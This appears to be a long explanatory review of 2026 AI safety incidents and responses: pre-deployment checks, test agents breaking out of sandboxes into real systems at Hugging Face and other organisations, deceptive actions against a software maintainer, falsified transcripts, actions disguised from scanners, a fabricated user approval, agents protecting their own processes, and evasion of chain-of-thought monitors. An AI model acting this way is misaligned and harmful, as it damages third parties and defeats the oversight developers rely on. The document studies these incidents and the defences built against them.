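If a rare action occurs in a share *p* of completions, the chance that it never occurs in *n* completions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers need about 3/*p* completions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is about 30,000 at a rate of 0.01%. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of completions, so a test would have needed at least 1.5 million. Even that many would be enough only if the test resembled real work and someone noticed the one bad case among them.

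A longer hold would therefore have solved only part of the problem. With a few weeks, the testers could have produced more transcripts and looked for less obvious failures. But they would still have had difficulty simulating a session that runs for hours on a connected computer, and a small group could not have matched the variety of the whole company's work. To get that variety, Anthropic would have had to let more people use the model, which the hold existed to prevent.

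The training records might have been a better warning. Anthropic's automated review flagged the model for expanding its access within its training environment in about 0.2% of episodes, and the model reached the internet in training by the same method it used in the sandbox incident. The 24-hour check included a review of recent RL behaviour, but the 0.2% figure covers much of the training process, so some of those episodes may have come after 24 February. Anthropic wrote that it had seen loosely similar behaviour in training and was concerned, but could not tell how this would carry over to real use.

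Anthropic called the exercise "a coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks, considered it worth having and promised to repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot and to run more of them inside the software that staff use for agents. Its defence of the check is fair, because a day adds little to months of training and a model that readily tried to steal its own weights would probably have failed. But the check gave much weaker grounds for letting staff leave the model unsupervised for hours.

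### Outside criticism

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, accepted that testing before deployment is necessary but argued that it can no longer be the main means of control. They would rely more on releasing a model in stages, monitoring it in use, handling incidents and periodically renewing its authorisation. They also noted that Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural suite. A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

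Verma and Tkeshelashvili also objected to a comparison in the system card. Anthropic had likened the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a novice guide by leading them on harder climbs. They replied that people can choose not to climb a mountain, whereas those who depend on AI are more like passengers on an aircraft.

The history of Mythos Preview supports their main argument, since internal use revealed what the tests had missed. But offline monitoring finds an incident only after it has happened, so it could not have retracted the details the model had already posted on public websites. For irreversible actions, the developer still needs either a test beforehand or a barrier that blocks them. Live monitoring helps only if it can stop the action before it takes effect.

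Commentators also noticed that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the third version of the RSP, came out on 24 February, the day staff received Mythos Preview. The most capable model it discussed was Claude Opus 4.6. The RSP requires such a report to also cover a model in internal use if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Critics asked why the company had left out a model it considered worrying enough to hold back for a day.

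Anthropic may not yet have made that determination. It later admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally. But it had arranged the hold because it was "sufficiently concerned about the potential risks of such a model". Anthropic seems unlikely to have evaded the rule on purpose, because it could have avoided the question by waiting until 25 February to give staff access. The company does not appear to have answered the critics publicly.

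Anthropic published its assessment of the model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), 42 days after staff began using it. The company rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. By then Anthropic was using the model throughout the company for research, training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things covered by the assessment. Anthropic also acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

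### The check in later models

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, has no section on a check before internal use. Anthropic may still have held the check, as it promised, without giving it a section. It reported that staff had used snapshots of the new model substantially before its release, and that offline monitoring covered most internal traffic.

The monitoring showed that Mythos 5, the next model of the same class, got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. This behaviour had surprised Anthropic in the spring, but by then the company knew to look for it. In one case, the model invented a message in which a user approved a change to an experiment, then made the change. In another, several agents accidentally placed in the same workspace shut down one another's processes and tried to protect their own.

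Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 provides more evidence about the check. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report describes a formal review before internal deployment. One of the models it covers, Model 2, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. Anthropic first deployed it on a limited scale, in parts of the company with better controls. The review had a "much shorter duration" than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the evidence came from older snapshots.

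This version of the check has a clear advantage over February's because widening access in stages lets more people try the model while the company can still contain it. This eases the conflict between keeping the group small and making the test realistic. But a discussion of older snapshots is weaker evidence than a dozen assessments of the version that staff are about to receive. It is also unclear whether the review of Model 2 took longer than 24 hours.

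Thezvi welcomed the review but suggested that the main examination should perhaps come before wide internal use, which may pose the greatest danger. But internal use also supplies much of the evidence. Anthropic again reported on monitoring during internal deployment for Opus 5. With Fable 5.1, it raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, partly because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It is uncertain whether Anthropic held back either of these models, or Fable 5.2 in November, for a fixed period before staff could use them as agents.

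Because the check is so short, much depends on the monitoring that follows. According to thezvi, automated monitors read a large share of agentic work, and a second stage removes false alarms before researchers examine about 50 cases a week. The second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. A commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on sensitive computing clusters. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models.

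Anthropic had also begun to strengthen its barriers in early April, because its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older access controls. It moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Unlike the 24-hour hold, this block has no end date, and it applies to every snapshot run on those clusters.

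## Safety tests that reached the live internet in 2026

During 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the live internet in tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's spring effort to strengthen its barriers covered its own systems, but the company admitted at the end of August that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. OpenAI had also left some internal evaluations with fewer safeguards than its products.

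Most of these tests measured hacking ability. A typical one is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Developers use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, so they switch off the filters that would block hacking in a product. Safety then depends mostly on how well the practice network is isolated.

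| Test | Connection | Models | Missing safeguards | Harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July test | Sealed by design, but the agents got out | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Misuse filters, automated review, monitoring of reasoning | Break-ins at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself | 11 days |
| Anthropic's partner-run tests | Open by mistake | Four Claude models, in tests of the kind Anthropic runs before release | Misuse filters, live monitoring | Break-ins at several organisations, stolen data | About three months for the oldest of the first three cases, over six for a fourth |
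| Meta's partner-run test | Open by mistake | Muse Spark 1.1, released in July | Some safety limits, according to a US senator | Break-in at one organisation | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Open on purpose | Mythos 5 (limited release) and GPT-5.6 Sol (general release) | Misuse filters, live monitoring | Attempts to deceive real people, no serious damage found | Three days |
| Anthropic's ordinary evaluations and internal use | Open on purpose | Claude models, at least one of them on general release | Restrictions existed, but Claude worked around some | Minimal, according to Anthropic | About two months in one case |

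### OpenAI's sealed test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, each supposedly working alone. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July while the tests were running, played a smaller part.

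The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that fetched software packages from it, and this service failed as a check. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

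An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents, 11 days after they had reached the internet. Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. Agents in training had reached the internet through the same service on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were online again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. The alarms worked, at least in June and July, but the managers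 responsible for the response did not know that the agents were communicating with one another, so they repaired the service and overlooked the larger problem.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

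The agents could already produce the correct flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them as well. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents wrote that they would not take part in something clearly unethical. Another recognised that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation.

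Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, because agents had learned to disguise some of their commands. The falsifications were small, but they matter for any safeguard that relies on reading transcripts, and for the investigation itself, which relied on them too.

The investigation had other limits. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many so long that they relied on AI agents for much of the reading, though they considered the agents often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they wrote that it had made no undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted them to the events of 7 to 13 July. The researchers say the permitted period began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The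 training incidents in May and the later break-in at OpenAI were outside their remit, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

### An open connection that nobody noticed

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for tests in which Claude had got online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, all in tests built by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for several developers.

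The check that failed here was simpler than OpenAI's. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Nobody had checked the connection or monitored the runs live. Anthropic had also turned off the misuse filters, although the models had their normal safety training.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time it eventually recognised that the system was real, and each time it carried on.
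- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

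Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes every run in which Claude might have got online, and in many of them it probably never did, so this figure is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has a connection.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start looking for incidents of its own, and by the next day it had found three, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts revealed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

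Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude's ability to recognise bad behaviour by other versions of Claude.

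Meta had used the same testing company. On 5 August it disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation after an error by its testing partner gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Shepparton News named the partner as Irregular. Meta did not name the model, but SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, citing a report by The Information. It is unclear whether the test came before or after the model's July release.

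In a letter two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta isolated its tests, detected unusual activity, and authorised reduced safety limits during evaluations. Meta's and Anthropic's cases also show a risk that neither company could see alone. Outside testing is supposed to provide an independent check, but when several developers use the same contractor, one kind of mistake can expose all of them at once.

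### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. The developers' misuse filters were off for the same reason.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. AISI found 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. This makes the figures weaker evidence of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions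 than of what it could do.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI had not previously seen a model target real people with this kind of deception.

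The first of these actions took place on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but AISI was also luckier. Its general security monitoring caught the traffic afterwards, and it had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. AISI acknowledged that several cases had come close to going the other way and that human vigilance had determined the outcome.

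AISI found no resulting harm, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes actions that "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be true because a failed attempt still takes up a volunteer's time and weakens their trust.

AISI had not put a barrier between the agents and the internet. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and wrote that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough. The agents began contacting strangers four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

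### Ordinary tests on real websites

In the fourth kind of test, which looked the least dangerous, Anthropic routinely sent Claude to real websites during evaluations and internal work, much as a customer might. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated 9 October, describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site, obtained data that the site kept behind a fee or an access token, got around limits in its page-fetching tool, or used a basic flaw to run commands on someone else's server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

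Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the hacking tests. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model on general release, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

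This case did not require an advanced model or an escape. Early web-agent researchers checked each action by hand, but a large developer now runs too many evaluations for that to be practical.

### Faulty configuration or bad behaviour

In July Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to configuration, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). It argued that Claude had been given false information. A model that believes it is in a closed exercise will treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise, and in a capture-the-flag challenge its instructions are to attack.

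Anthropic also found the comparison between models somewhat encouraging. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but rejected it, and the newest model stopped.

By 31 August Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew part of the July explanation, saying the company should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

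The change was based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. These signs made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

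In another experiment, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the model had been during the attack, when it had even treated the computers' date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that some of its statements overstated its confidence.

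The experiments also made the July comparison much less encouraging. When Anthropic restarted the research model that had stopped by itself, the model kept attacking on most of the other attempts, so its restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive than it had seemed. It had treated the company as real but the attack as permitted, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. Stating the rules more clearly might have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but it seems a less reliable remedy for Mythos 5.

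Each explanation accounts for part of what happened. The open connection explains how Claude could reach real companies, and Anthropic is surely correct that isolation would have prevented the harm. But the connection doesn't explain why a model with good evidence that it was online kept attacking. AISI's test makes a purely operational explanation harder to accept, because the same model was deliberately given internet access in that test and still acted against real people.

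AISI's test had faults, however. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, either. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution. It is unclear how far the agent understood that the people were real.

At OpenAI, configuration and behaviour are even harder to separate. The company had connected the sandboxes to a vulnerable service, set tasks that may have been impossible and left its monitors off. The agents still had to attack that service to get out, and some of them wrote that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded cheating by probing the company's infrastructure, and that this cheating had increased during the run. Part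 of the bad behaviour therefore came from an earlier configuration error in the scoring of the training tasks.

Anthropic looked for a comparable cause but found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in its training records but did not become more common as training went on.

If configuration were the only problem, sealing the tests well would solve it and the models could then safely go online, but if the models are also reckless, they would still be dangerous once online. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Anthropic thinks the severe behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. The October cases fit that view reasonably well, though they suggest that a milder tendency to push past restrictions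 does appear in everyday work.

### Offline by default

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations, and briefly paused its own hacking tests too. Both had resumed by 31 August under new rules, which apply to every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking.

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection goes to the service that runs the model, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
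- Before the real runs, testers let the model try to escape, under close supervision and without an internet connection. They also check that the task has a solution.
- The instructions state which systems the model may attack and forbid the rest. They should say "You should not access the internet", which remains valid if the barrier fails, instead of telling the model that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and ends the exercise if the model goes outside its limits.

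If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide case by case whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went wrong. The company's own evaluations now have a classifier that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. While reviewing recent tests, Anthropic found that models had used several other faulty sandbox settings, though without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

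It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most RL had resumed with a similar classifier, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better version of the classifier. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted such measures to come "proactively" next time.

Some of the list resembles the layered barriers and tripwires that Babcock and colleagues proposed in 2017. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, and the list corrects that weakness.

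Anthropic tested the new monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but newer offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A monitor that checks where the traffic is going should be harder to mislead in this way.

AISI now requires a positive reason each time it allows internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its hacking tests. OpenAI first locked away the research model's weights and paused some training. It has since gone further than AISI by using its stored web for RL and most evaluations.

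The August rules mainly covered hacking tests and left Anthropic's ordinary evaluations with live web access. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company cut that access for its internal evaluations in October. It is uncertain whether the suspension was still in force in early December.

The results of METR's review of the Anthropic incidents are also uncertain. By 9 September, METR and Anthropic had signed an extendable agreement for an initial eight weeks. It gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. As agreed, the investigation is broader than the one at OpenAI, where METR spent six days on the premises. Until METR's findings are available, explanations of Claude's behavior rest mainly on Anthropic's analysis of its own models.

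### What offline tests can miss

A model tested offline will seem less dangerous than it is and has no real people to deal with. Because Mythos 5 could find a real software maintainer, AISI learned that the model would invent people to deceive one. This was useful to know, but the test imposed on a maintainer who had not agreed to take part.

A model may also behave differently when it thinks its environment is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret. They might behave well on the real internet, or they might mistake it for a simulation and act on that belief, as Mythos 5 had.

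More realistic simulations may not solve this. If a developer makes its practice networks as lifelike as possible, its models have good reason to think a lifelike network is practice. Anthropic noted in its July explanation that hacking exercises commonly contain realistic details, so a realistic target is not by itself a clear sign that the exercise has ended. Training a model to stop whenever it is unsure would be safer but would make it less useful in legitimate exercises.

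Anthropic's edited transcripts partly solve this problem, because researchers can use them to study a real encounter with the internet without reconnecting the model. But this works only after something has gone wrong online. Otherwise, testers can connect the model only to selected sites and watch it live, which is roughly what AISI plans. This preserves some realism and limits the damage, but testers will not learn what the model does with the sites they leave out.

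Employees and customers normally use a model with its safeguards on, which may reduce the danger of leaving its first contact with the live web to them. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Partners with access to Mythos 5 do not have the same protection, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing rules for how they should contain the model.

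## OpenAI's long-running model and GPT-6 Astra: access withdrawn and restored

Before the July tests went wrong, OpenAI had already paused its staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model did not always stop when it reached the limits of its sandbox. OpenAI strengthened its checks and then restored limited use. In August it took a similar step on a larger scale, delaying GPT-6 Astra while it rebuilt the security of its research systems.

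### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the first case, which involved the model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, about two months earlier. OpenAI gave its staff limited access to the model and monitored what it did.

When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which ask participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in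 it.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious damage, and the contest probably gained from it. But OpenAI could not take the idea back, which would have mattered a great deal if the result had been more sensitive.

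In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then disguised its actions to the scanner. It did not hide this from the user, and explained its purpose in its comments and reasoning. The scanner failed because it checked actions one at a time, and each could look acceptable by itself.

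### How staff got it back

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found its models tended to lose track of them. It built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

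To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. The test was limited because the model did not always misbehave in the same way when replayed, and tasks chosen for past failures are a poor test for new kinds of failure.

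"Low severity" also covers a wide range of behavior. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into computers assigned to other employees, but failed. In another, it ran a command to end every process it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. OpenAI may be right that little was at stake, but both outcomes were mild partly because the attempts failed.

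By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time. The next day, it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In August, OpenAI explained that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every use of tools in research. The company had learned to monitor whole sessions when employees used the long-running model, but it was not yet doing so in the hacking tests.

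### The August pauses

OpenAI first responded to the break-in by halting research-cluster workloads that could run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. The larger pauses came in the following weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 7 August |
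|---|---|---|
| Weeks after the July break-in | OpenAI pauses RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and holds its largest planned RL run | – |
| 7 August | It announces that Astra may have critical hacking ability, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules | 0 |
| 18 August | It describes the RL pause publicly; the largest run and many Astra workloads are still on hold | 11 |
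| 28 August | It restarts the largest run | 21 |
| 1 September | It concludes that Astra has reached the critical level | 25 |
| 3 September | It begins to release GPT-6 Astra | 24 + 3 = 27 |

"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI first judged that it could not rule out Astra meeting this definition on the night of 6 August, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

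The evidence became firmer over the next three and a half weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

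OpenAI's reasons for pausing are hard to separate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although according to its own post, the first pause began immediately after that incident. The framework had also committed OpenAI to pausing development at the critical level. The break-in and Astra probably both mattered, the first by exposing the weakness and the second by making it urgent.

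Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of August, however, Anthropic had paused its own higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

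During the 27-day delay, OpenAI kept training and testing Astra wherever the work met the new, stricter requirements, and staff were using the model before its launch. The largest RL run was for future versions of Astra, so holding back that run delayed OpenAI's next models more than this one.

### What OpenAI required before release

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions by itself. It put these measures in place before 3 September:

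- isolated environments for training and testing, with restricted networks and tools, and encryption for saved copies of the weights;
- monitoring of everything Astra did with tools inside the company, and a similar system for customers;
- an alignment evaluation that could block staff access;
- further training to refuse harmful requests, after which Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking prompts designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol;
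- stricter refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

OpenAI also limited the most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. On this basis it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not publicly define in advance what result would have delayed the release further. TechRadar reported that the staggered rollout frustrated users and that Altman apologised, which suggests that even a delay of a few days puts a company under pressure.

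The isolation rules address the weakness that appeared in July, when one faulty service let agents reach the internet. OpenAI designed the new network so that breaking into a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to get out. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and began using its own models to attack the barriers.

### Monitoring all of Astra's tool use

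From 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring rule beyond RL and evaluations with tools to all of Astra's tool use, including ordinary use by staff.

The monitoring starts with small classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.

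Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. They then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass, which is about as long as the long-running model needed to find a weakness in its sandbox. In the September incident with the research agent, the job ran well past that limit. The monitor can stop a customer's task by itself. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user can then review the action and continue, while in the API the task ends.

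OpenAI says monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used, on average, though the figure varies greatly between workloads. If running a model takes 1,000 processor-hours, monitoring it would take about 200 more, a sixth of the total. This is a considerable burden for a company short of computing power, and a competitor that skipped monitoring could run more models on the same hardware.

Much of the monitoring depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the company knew models might learn to hide their intentions there and had designed its training to make that less likely. Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote.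 When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

These tests measured what Astra can do when asked, so they do not show that it hides things unprompted. OpenAI also found that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without access to the model's reasoning. The greater danger is in subtle cases, such as deliberately poor safety research, which looks much like an honest mistake. OpenAI wrote that if the trend continued in later models, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

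### The check before staff access

The Astra system card's section on internal deployment describes two steps before employees can generally use an Astra model as a coding agent. The model must first pass the alignment evaluations that can block its use. OpenAI then deploys it under restrictions for an initial period before widening access. Monitoring covers all tool use throughout and alerts people who can stop the work.

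This resembles Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview, but usefully adds an intermediate stage. At Anthropic in February, access went straight from a small testing group to general staff use, whereas OpenAI now has a stage in between, much as it did with the long-running model. Anthropic, however, published the length of its hold and named most of the tests. OpenAI's card gives neither the pass mark nor the length of the restricted period, which could be an afternoon or a month.

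### Replaying old work with a new model

Deployment simulation is meant to find failures before they happen, whereas a restricted deployment finds them by letting them happen on a small scale. Simulation also needs no live connection. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does it.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, after removing identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with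 the forecast.

This has an advantage over ordinary safety tests, which mostly use prompts chosen for their difficulty. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it will be, and they tend to look like tests.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. They measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half or twice the true rate counts as an error of 2. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the true rate.

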